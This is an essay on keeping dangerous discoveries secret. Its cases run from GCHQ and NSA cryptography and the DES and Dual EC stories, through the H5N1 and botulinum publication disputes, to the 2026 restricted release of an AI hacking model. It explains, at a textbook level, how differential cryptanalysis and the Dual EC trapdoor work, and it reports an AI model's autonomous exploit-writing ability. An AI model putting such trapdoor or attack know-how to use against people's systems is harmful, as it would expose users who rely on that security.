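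GCHQ seems to have made little use of its lead. In an internal paper of December 1977, which the same contributor quotes, Ellis wrote that the method was only then "being considered for possible applications". Many colleagues feared spoofing, in which an impostor issues a public key under someone else's name. Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, but Ellis's history describes no GCHQ equivalent. Schneier concluded that GCHQ had found the mathematics but missed its significance. Ellis apparently agreed to some extent. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, he told Diffie in 1982 that "you did more with it than we did". However, Ellis's history deliberately names no applications, so there may have been some that nobody has disclosed.

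Ellis defended the secrecy, writing that most scientists get value from their work by publishing it, whereas cryptographers get the most from theirs by keeping adversaries ignorant. He thought an agency should reveal a secret only once it can gain nothing more from it. This argument is reasonable for 1973, when few civilians had computers to connect and easy key distribution would have made a foreign army's messages harder to read. It is weaker for the two decades after 1977, when anyone could read about the method in a library. By then secrecy could hide at most what GCHQ knew and when, and it denied three employees credit for one of the main inventions of the century.

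### The fight over academic publication

The NSA reacted to Diffie and Hellman's work as if a secret had leaked. According to an internal agency history, declassified in 2009 and quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the pair had used no classified material, but the NSA "regarded the technique as classified". Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, later claimed that the agency had discovered public-key methods itself in the early 1970s. Nobody had verified his claim when *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported it.

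In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing on cryptography, or presenting it at a Cornell symposium that October, could break the State Department's arms export rules. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman said the agency had not tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

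Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. A list of forbidden topics would have been an attention hazard, because it would have shown people where to look. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman. He warned, however, that the university could not pay a fine or go to prison for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood silently on the stage while Hellman, whom the university could defend more easily, presented their papers. The government took no action. By then a magazine had described RSA, and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the technical report.

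The next dispute involved a secrecy order. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a device for encrypting computer data, and a university foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received an NSA-sponsored order to tell nobody about it except federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. It also required him to list everyone who had seen the work, although his department may have sent the technical report to anyone who asked. Newspapers took up the case, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June.

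Inman told Congress that the Davida order had been a well-meant attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed, and that a middle-level employee had made the decision. If Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent, the agency would not have requested an order. Around the same day, the NSA had obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler invented by three men in Seattle. The agency's own staff disagreed about that case, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts both cases and found no law or policy that gave the NSA the control over outside cryptography research that its officials had claimed.

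Inman wanted such a law. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, quotes him as saying publicly that he was concerned the government had "too little" power over outside cryptography, not too much. His draft bill made no progress in Congress, and the Justice Department had already advised that using the arms export rules to restrain private cryptographic publications was unconstitutional. At his request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer.

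The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Its members had neither sought nor received security clearances, and they accepted the danger as a working assumption. In 1981 they recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become a step towards a compulsory one.

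*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this procedure and found security problems in two, which it settled with the authors. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) nevertheless repeats a journalist's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. The count is better evidence than that judgement, and 46 papers is a substantial number in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. But it doesn't show how many authors changed their behaviour, since MIT was already sending all its cryptography results to the agency when it sent them to other experts.

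The review put little burden on researchers and let the NSA see papers before they appeared in print, but it could not stop the kind of paper the agency feared most. Wallerstein reports that the NSA worried a "blockbuster" might slip through, especially as authors submitted papers to journals at the same time. He also doubted that other sciences could copy the arrangement, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and one agency competent to review their work. The system lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites an August 1989 *New York Times* report that somebody had distributed a paper on codes despite government objections. The paper's author was Merkle, who by then worked at Xerox.

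Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new methods had spread much more slowly than he had expected, because almost no one outside governments wanted encryption. Less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected, so the harm to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He also said he would now worry less about protecting the NSA's ability to eavesdrop and more about how soon companies could get good encryption, since foreign spies had stolen parts of the F-35 fighter's design from poorly protected computers.

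### Differential cryptanalysis and the DES cipher

While the NSA argued with academics, it was also advising on the cipher that American banks and companies would use. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the National Bureau of Standards adopted it in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. The cipher relied on eight tables of apparently arbitrary numbers, and many people suspected that these hid a trapdoor. The suspicion led to a classified Senate inquiry, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence summarised in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*.

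Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, unintentionally supplied part of the answer. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described a new attack that could break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full 16-round cipher resisted the attack remarkably well.

The attack works by comparing pairs of messages. In each round, DES combines part of the message with part of the key using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then passes the result through the eight tables, each of which replaces six bits with four. An attacker who follows one message soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every table. But if two messages *a* and *b* meet the same key *k*, the key cancels out of the difference between them:

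(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key. Some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference, a particular output difference appears in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give 2. The attacker links likely differences from round to round into a predicted path, and encrypts many pairs of messages. A pair that ends with the predicted difference has probably followed that path, and this reveals bits of the key.

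IBM's designers had known all this by 1974. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explained how they had chosen the tables to defeat the attack, which they called the T attack. One rule was that no output difference could appear in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Another rule made the attacker's best pattern less likely to succeed. That pattern has to succeed in every second round, each time with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Over the 12 rounds that matter, it must succeed six times, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. Biham and Shamir estimated that an attacker would need roughly that many messages, all of which the target's own machine would have to encrypt.

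Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES, explained that IBM kept the design rules secret after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so would have reduced the American advantage over other countries. He said openly that he had strong opinions about DES, but the technique's poor performance against the full cipher supports his account.

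From 1977 to 1990, DES users had protection against an attack they had never heard of, while people who relied on other ciphers often did not. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and outside researchers broke versions of it in 1988 and 1990 with early forms of the same attack. Any agency that already knew the attack could have broken them sooner. The secrecy was partly meant to leave foreign governments exposed, but it also exposed American companies that used home-made ciphers.

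DES users got this protection, but they also got a shorter key. The NSA had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, according to Corrigan-Gibbs. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made exhaustive search 256 times easier. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". He later acknowledged that it had wanted encryption strong enough to protect companies from competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort. In 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

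The designers of DES did not know every attack either. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, developed *linear cryptanalysis*, which needed less data than Biham and Shamir's attack. Coppersmith recalled that IBM had not included the rule that would have best protected DES against it. Open publication might have revealed such gaps earlier, though even Matsui's attack was impractical against a real bank.

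| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Exclusive period | Holders' own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | More than 6 years | 1997 |
| Encryption based on two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

The exclusive periods in the table could be too long, because another country's agency may have made the same discovery and also kept quiet.

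### Dual EC and the suspected hidden key

Cryptographic programs need unpredictable numbers to make keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, approved four random-number generators. One of them, Dual EC DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

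Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is extremely hard. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result as random output, then multiplies *P* by *s* to get its next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. This person sees some output and tries the 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator held back, which recovers the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

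*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and *sP* yields the generator's next secret number. The holder of *d* can then predict all later output, after seeing only about 32 bytes. For everyone else the generator still looks random.

The standard did not explain where *Q* came from. A NIST cryptographer had asked a colleague on the project about this in 2004, according to emails NIST later released. The colleague replied that *Q* was essentially a public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected choosing it another way and did not want the matter discussed publicly.

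Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, gave the public warning at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed how the trapdoor would work but did not accuse anyone of building it. They could not have proved that anyone had, because finding *d* from the two points is the problem that the system makes hard. NIST kept the generator in its standard. RSA Security had already made it the default in a widely used software toolkit, and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract to make it the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

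In September 2013, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC after *The New York Times* reported on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that pointed to a deliberate trapdoor. NIST dropped the generator from its draft standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Nobody has published the NSA's *d*, but the emails, the leak and the agency's control of the design together make it likely that one existed.

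An outsider would not have rediscovered *d* as Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack on DES, because *d* is an arbitrary number rather than a fact about nature. A trapdoor is still not necessarily safer for its holder than an ordinary secret, because an intruder can replace *Q*. Juniper Networks, a maker of network security equipment, had used Dual EC with a different *Q*. In 2012 somebody broke into its code and substituted another *Q*, and could then decrypt traffic that customers believed was private. Juniper disclosed the intrusion only in December 2015.

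GCHQ's silence in the 1970s left outsiders no worse off than before, since nobody was acting on its advice. The NSA's silence was different because banks, software companies and NIST relied on its recommendations. It used secret knowledge to strengthen the tables in DES and, very probably, to plant a weakness in Dual EC. In both cases outsiders saw only unexplained numbers. Coppersmith's 1994 account of DES may have encouraged people to give the agency the benefit of the doubt on Dual EC.

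In 2014 an outside committee told NIST that it should be able to assess the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. The following year Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor. Designers can avoid suspicion of a trapdoor by deriving their constants from a public source, such as the digits of pi, so that anyone can check that nobody chose them for a hidden purpose.

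## Bird flu research and the attempt to share results with a chosen few

The attack on DES stayed secret for about 16 years because few people knew of it and all of them kept quiet. Virologists, by contrast, usually publish quickly and depend on samples from other countries. When two teams made a dangerous form of bird flu in 2011, US officials tried a middle course of publishing the conclusions and giving the full results only to people who needed them.

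### Two experiments with ferrets

H5N1 is a flu virus that has devastated bird populations and occasionally infects people, mostly through direct contact with infected birds. It did not spread between people, but it often killed those who caught it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 confirmed human cases and 340 deaths as of January 2012, a fatality rate of 59 percent. Some virologists thought this figure greatly overestimated the true rate, because hospitals tested only the severely ill. Others defended a range of 30 to 80 percent.

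Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo wanted to know whether bird flu could evolve to spread between mammals. With US government funding, each team produced a mutated virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among people. If the same mutations turned up in wild or farmed birds, health agencies would have an early warning. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

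US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board could only advise and, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and that selected researchers get the full versions. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that the board did not want to keep the information from people with a legitimate need to know.

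A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. The pause eventually lasted a year.

### The case for withholding the details

The board thought publication could do more harm than good. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse, and secondarily about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work.

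The best reason for restricting this kind of research is that nobody can patch a pathogen the way a company patches software. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the first vaccine doses arrived about six months after scientists identified the virus, and by then it had spread around the world. Covid-19 vaccines came unusually fast but still took most of a year to reach the first members of the public. A virus that spreads between people also copies itself, so an attacker with few resources could cause a pandemic with a single, irreversible release.

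Redaction also seemed likely to do little harm. Flu surveillance laboratories and vaccine developers were the main groups that could use the exact mutations to protect the public. Most readers of *Science* would lose nothing of practical value if the journal left the mutations out, as long as those few specialists could get them some other way.

Publication could increase the risk of accidents too, by encouraging more laboratories to work with such viruses. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work in one laboratory on a virulent, transmissible flu virus carried a chance of between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of starting a pandemic. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of laboratory-years, the chance of at least one pandemic is

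1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, which gives a chance of between 1 and about 10 percent. Fouchier replied that the precautions in his own laboratory made the true figure many orders of magnitude lower. Both estimates rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. But in the same year, leading US government laboratories reported shipping live anthrax by mistake, finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminating a mild bird flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they make very low estimates of human error harder to believe.

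Supporters of full publication answered that the virus might acquire the mutations in nature, and that health workers could not look for mutations they did not know about. They also doubted that redaction would stop a capable laboratory, since Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked. This objection to redaction is fair for expert virologists, but less convincing for the less expert people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who would have needed the detailed paper.

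### Why selective sharing failed

Selective sharing needed somebody to hold the full papers, judge requests for them and answer for any leak. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes board member Ken Berns as saying that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

Whoever took the job would have had to decide which countries qualified. The need was greatest in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry, including Indonesia, Vietnam, Egypt and China. A US agency could hardly refuse these countries on security grounds and still claim that the plan protected public health. But if it admitted every affected country, along with the laboratories and vaccine companies that served it, hundreds of people might see the details, and any of those people could share them further.

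Some of these countries also had a claim on the results because the experiments used virus samples from countries with outbreaks. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples after learning that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The World Health Organization (WHO) spent four years negotiating a settlement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of May 2011, under which countries provide viruses and receive a fairer share of the benefits. On 30 December 2011, ten days after the board's advice became public, the WHO warned in a statement included in the National Academies' *Official Statements* that the new research could undermine the framework. A country would have little reason to keep providing viruses if it needed the US government's permission to read the resulting research.

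US law made the plan harder still. If a federal agency kept the full papers without classifying them, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Classifying them would have prevented this, but it would also have shut out nearly all the foreign health officials the plan was meant to serve, and it could have weakened cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Sending unpublished details to chosen foreigners could also have required export licences.

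Officials had only a few months to solve all this, because the journals planned to print the redacted versions in March 2012. They might have succeeded if they had already had a list of recipients and an institution to manage it. Nobody had prepared either, because no one had previously tried to withhold the results of publicly funded biology after researchers had submitted them to a journal, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

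### The reversal and the Dutch export licence

The WHO brought together 22 participants from 11 countries in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They recommended extending the pause on new experiments and eventually publishing both papers in full. The group included Fouchier, Kawaoka, a representative of the US institute that had paid for the work, and a member of the American board (CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012). It therefore knew the science well, but several members had an interest in the outcome. Its report, summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Report on technical consultation on H5N1 research issues* (2012), found that relatively few genetic changes had been enough and that they could occur in nature, but did not estimate how likely this was.

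The US government asked its board to look at revised versions of the papers. The revisions gave more detail about how the viruses spread, and Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. On 30 March the board voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Most members now considered the work less dangerous than it had first seemed. Berns said the board had also changed its advice because redaction could not be made to work. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce that result.

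*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government ruled that sending Fouchier's revised paper to an American journal was an export of controlled technology under European Union rules and required a licence. Fouchier objected that the rules exempt basic scientific research, and at first threatened to send the paper without permission. He applied for a licence under protest in April and received it within days. *Science* published the paper on 21 June.

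Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it had not needed the licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government, reasoning that judges should read the exemption for basic research narrowly when a result might help someone make a biological weapon. An appeals court set that ruling aside in July 2015, but only because the centre had received its licence and so had nothing more to gain from the case. This left the underlying question open, as in the American disputes over the hydrogen bomb article and the Snuffle program.

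The dispute delayed Kawaoka's paper by about two months and Fouchier's by about three, counting from the planned publication in March. This did little harm to health agencies. The year-long pause in experiments, including work on how such viruses spread, did more. During the months of secrecy, other virologists had to argue about how dangerous the viruses were without seeing the data. Some of the alarm came from the mistaken belief that Fouchier's virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Readers of the full paper could have corrected this at once.

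### Botulinum "type H"

A medical journal tried a simpler form of withholding in 2013, when it published a discovery but omitted one piece of data. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, had found that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced an unfamiliar toxin. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis and can stop a patient breathing. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, antibodies that bind to the toxin and disable it. Scientists knew of seven types of toxin, A to G. In tests on mice, none of the standard antitoxins gave adequate protection against the new one, which the team named type H.

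The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the team's two papers in October 2013 without the gene sequence, which a skilled laboratory could have used to make the toxin. The researchers had consulted several federal agencies and planned to release the sequence once an effective treatment existed, whereas the H5N1 plan set no condition for ending its restriction.

That condition had been met from the start. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the bacterium's genome in December 2014. In June 2015 a team led by Susan Maslanka at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the supposed type H was a hybrid of types A and F, and that the type A antitoxin already in doctors' standard products neutralised it completely.

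The correction took about 20 months. Secrecy was probably not the only cause, because outside teams also needed the bacterium and had to separate the new toxin from a second one that the same strain produced. But the decision to withhold the gene sequence was based on a test result that few people could check, and withholding it made checking harder. If the original result had been right, 20 months of secrecy would have been reasonable, since releasing the gene for an untreatable poison would have been irreversible. The process was weak because nobody arranged for a second laboratory to repeat the antitoxin test promptly.

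### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The H5N1 papers reached the board after the experiments were over, when the only choice left was what to publish. American officials responded by moving the decision to an earlier stage, when scientists apply for funding. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might produce any of seven effects, such as making them spread more easily. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) reported that the available measures included classifying the research or ending its funding.

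In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added stricter rules for work like Fouchier's. An agency could fund it only if the virus could arise through natural evolution, no safer method could answer the question, and the researchers expected to share the results widely. The last condition avoided another attempt at selective sharing, because the government would not fund research if it did not want the results shared widely. Epstein considers the first condition the most important. If a virus would never have arisen in nature, the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it, so research on how to fight it has little value.

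After the laboratory accidents of 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Funding resumed under new review rules in December 2017, and a broader policy followed in May 2024. Epstein points out that the 2024 policy dropped the requirement that the virus be able to arise naturally, but still covered only government-funded research. Critics complained that the successive policies had failed to stop the most dangerous experiments, according to Reason (2025).

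President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, stopped accepting new proposals for such work. The replacement was more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the list of pathogens with a ban that can apply to any pathogen. Agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen, if it could also do serious harm to society. The definition of serious harm includes information hazards. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban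 must submit it to a single government review body, which must make sure that it does not. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern.

Most of the policy is meant to stop research from producing dangerous knowledge, but it also affects who learns about research that comes close to doing so.

| Who learns of the work | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The university's own review committee | The analysis of risks and benefits, and the plan for reducing the risks |
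| The funding agency | The same documents, the names of key staff, and a yearly report on similar research that others pay for |
| The government review body | The full assessment and the researchers' written declarations |
| The White House science office, budget office and national security adviser | Yearly reports on reviewed projects and on privately funded work that universities have disclosed |
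| The public | A yearly report on the review body's recommendations, without sensitive details |

Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies can also contribute information to the reviews. Members of a university's committee may have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

Scientists may still publish approved work, but a funding agency can require them to manage sensitive information, for instance by warning a journal before they submit a paper. The policy creates no channel for sending withheld details to foreign health agencies, so officials facing another pair of papers like those of 2011 would have to improvise again. It also gives rejected applicants no right of appeal.

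The policy also leaves large gaps. Private companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow it. Researchers may use software to design new biological agents if no country or institution of concern is involved, and the rules apply only when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House promised to monitor AI in biology but did not ban its use in hazardous projects. AI developers therefore decide for themselves which biologists can use their models' riskier capabilities.

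Scientists on both sides of the old argument have criticised the policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the wording is so unclear that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. It adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that doctors can treat. The case for restricting tuberculosis research is much weaker than for research on a new pandemic flu. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

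The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish detailed guidance. NIH had said in July that the projects would stay suspended until both were in place (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH, 2026). In late November, Harvard Medical School still described the projects as paused in *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, and told staff to watch for the guidance.

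The same list includes a new control on materials. From 13 July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Screening can stop some people from building a pathogen even after they have read how, and nobody has to decide which scientists may see a paper.

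## Restricted release: who was allowed to use the strongest hacking models

The plan to share the bird flu papers failed partly because nobody had a list of recipients and no agency would manage one. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, it could draw up and manage the list itself. Because customers use the model over the internet, Anthropic could also admit organisations one at a time without giving them the weights.

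### How Anthropic chose its partners

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Anthropic did not train it to hack. Given a program and a short instruction, the model can look for weak points, test them and write a working attack with little human guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. The model completed all 32 steps of an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once.

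Anthropic reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the details but will later let anyone check that the company already had them.

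Anthropic began with organisations whose software many others depend on. It named twelve launch partners, including itself. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services run widely used operating systems, browsers or cloud services. Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom make chips or network equipment, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security software. The list also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. All twelve are headquartered in the United States, and some had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

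Partners received the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which it would charge $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to open-source organisations. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

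The first 50 or so partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new partners, so outsiders cannot check its choices.

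Anthropic kept almost complete control over access to the model. It decided to withhold the model and picked the users. It set no end date, but said a general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In June, it did not have such safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. It described no way for an excluded organisation to appeal. It suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually run such projects, similar to the neutral release board that researchers proposed after GPT-2.

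### Who was left out

US government agencies had uneven access. In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to cut the company off. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other civilian bodies defend themselves, did not have it, according to Axios. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and neither side would comment on why the agency had no access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration, which may have slowed it down.

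CISA, which specialises in civilian defence, got full access about two months after the launch, well after an agency that both attacks and defends computer systems. When CISA got full access, the White House still had not given it clear instructions for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By July, CISA was using the model to search government software for flaws, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*.

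| | April 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners and 40 or so others | Access | Moved to a "Specialized Access" tier in October |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | No access | Admitted in June, subject to security requirements |
| NSA | Access | Access |
| CISA | No access | Full access by mid-June |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No access | Expected to join, then learned that it would not |
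| Independent security researchers | No access | Qualifying professionals could apply for a later Mythos model from October |
| Firms controlled from China or Russia | Barred | Barred |

Anthropic had barred Chinese and Russian firms before Mythos Preview existed. It does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies whose majority owners are in countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. So Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky could not use even its public models.

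Independent researchers lacked access for a different reason. They search other companies' software for flaws and report them, often for a reward called a bug bounty. Anthropic selected organisations that could repair their own code, and most of these researchers have no code of their own to repair. But they were among the people most able to use the model well, and they now had to compete with companies that had it.

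### What the partners achieved with their head start

Mosk used the restricted release as a natural experiment. When someone discloses a software flaw, it usually receives an entry in a public international list. This let Mosk count the flaws disclosed each month in the products of 13 firms with access, which were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group was 267 Chinese firms that could not join at any point. The main estimate covers October 2025 to September 2026 and uses this equation:

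log(1 + *N*) = *firm effect* + *month effect* + *β* × *access* + *error*

*N* is the number of flaws disclosed in one firm's products in one month. The firm effect accounts for permanent differences, such as Microsoft having more software than a router maker, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. *Access* is 1 once a firm officially has the model and 0 otherwise. *β* is the remaining difference in growth, which Mosk estimated at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures for firms with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29.

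Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of those that a crash or a crafted input can reveal. Most of the growth came from flaws that firms published within three months of reserving an entry on the list, so firms were not just clearing a backlog of old reports. The average firm credited about 4 flaws a month to its own security team before the rise and 32 after it. These teams had access to the model, so this is the most direct evidence that it helped.

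Mosk also found that vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws that one large bug bounty programme sent them. That finding covers only flaws that have been disclosed and fixed. Across all 13 firms, the extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners had already found by late May. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. The partners therefore hold a large stock of unpublished flaws, which are also withheld capabilities.

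#### Independent researchers

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were no more likely to stop work altogether. Companies without the model may therefore have received some of the benefit, because skilled people had more reason to examine their software.

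The 57 percent drop is small in absolute terms: about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years, among the 981 who had done more than half of their 2024 work on partners' code. Some of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. The number of flaws that outsiders found in partners' products roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024. So the partners' search did not stop outsiders from finding flaws in these products, although it seems to have pushed some established researchers to work elsewhere.

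#### Attackers

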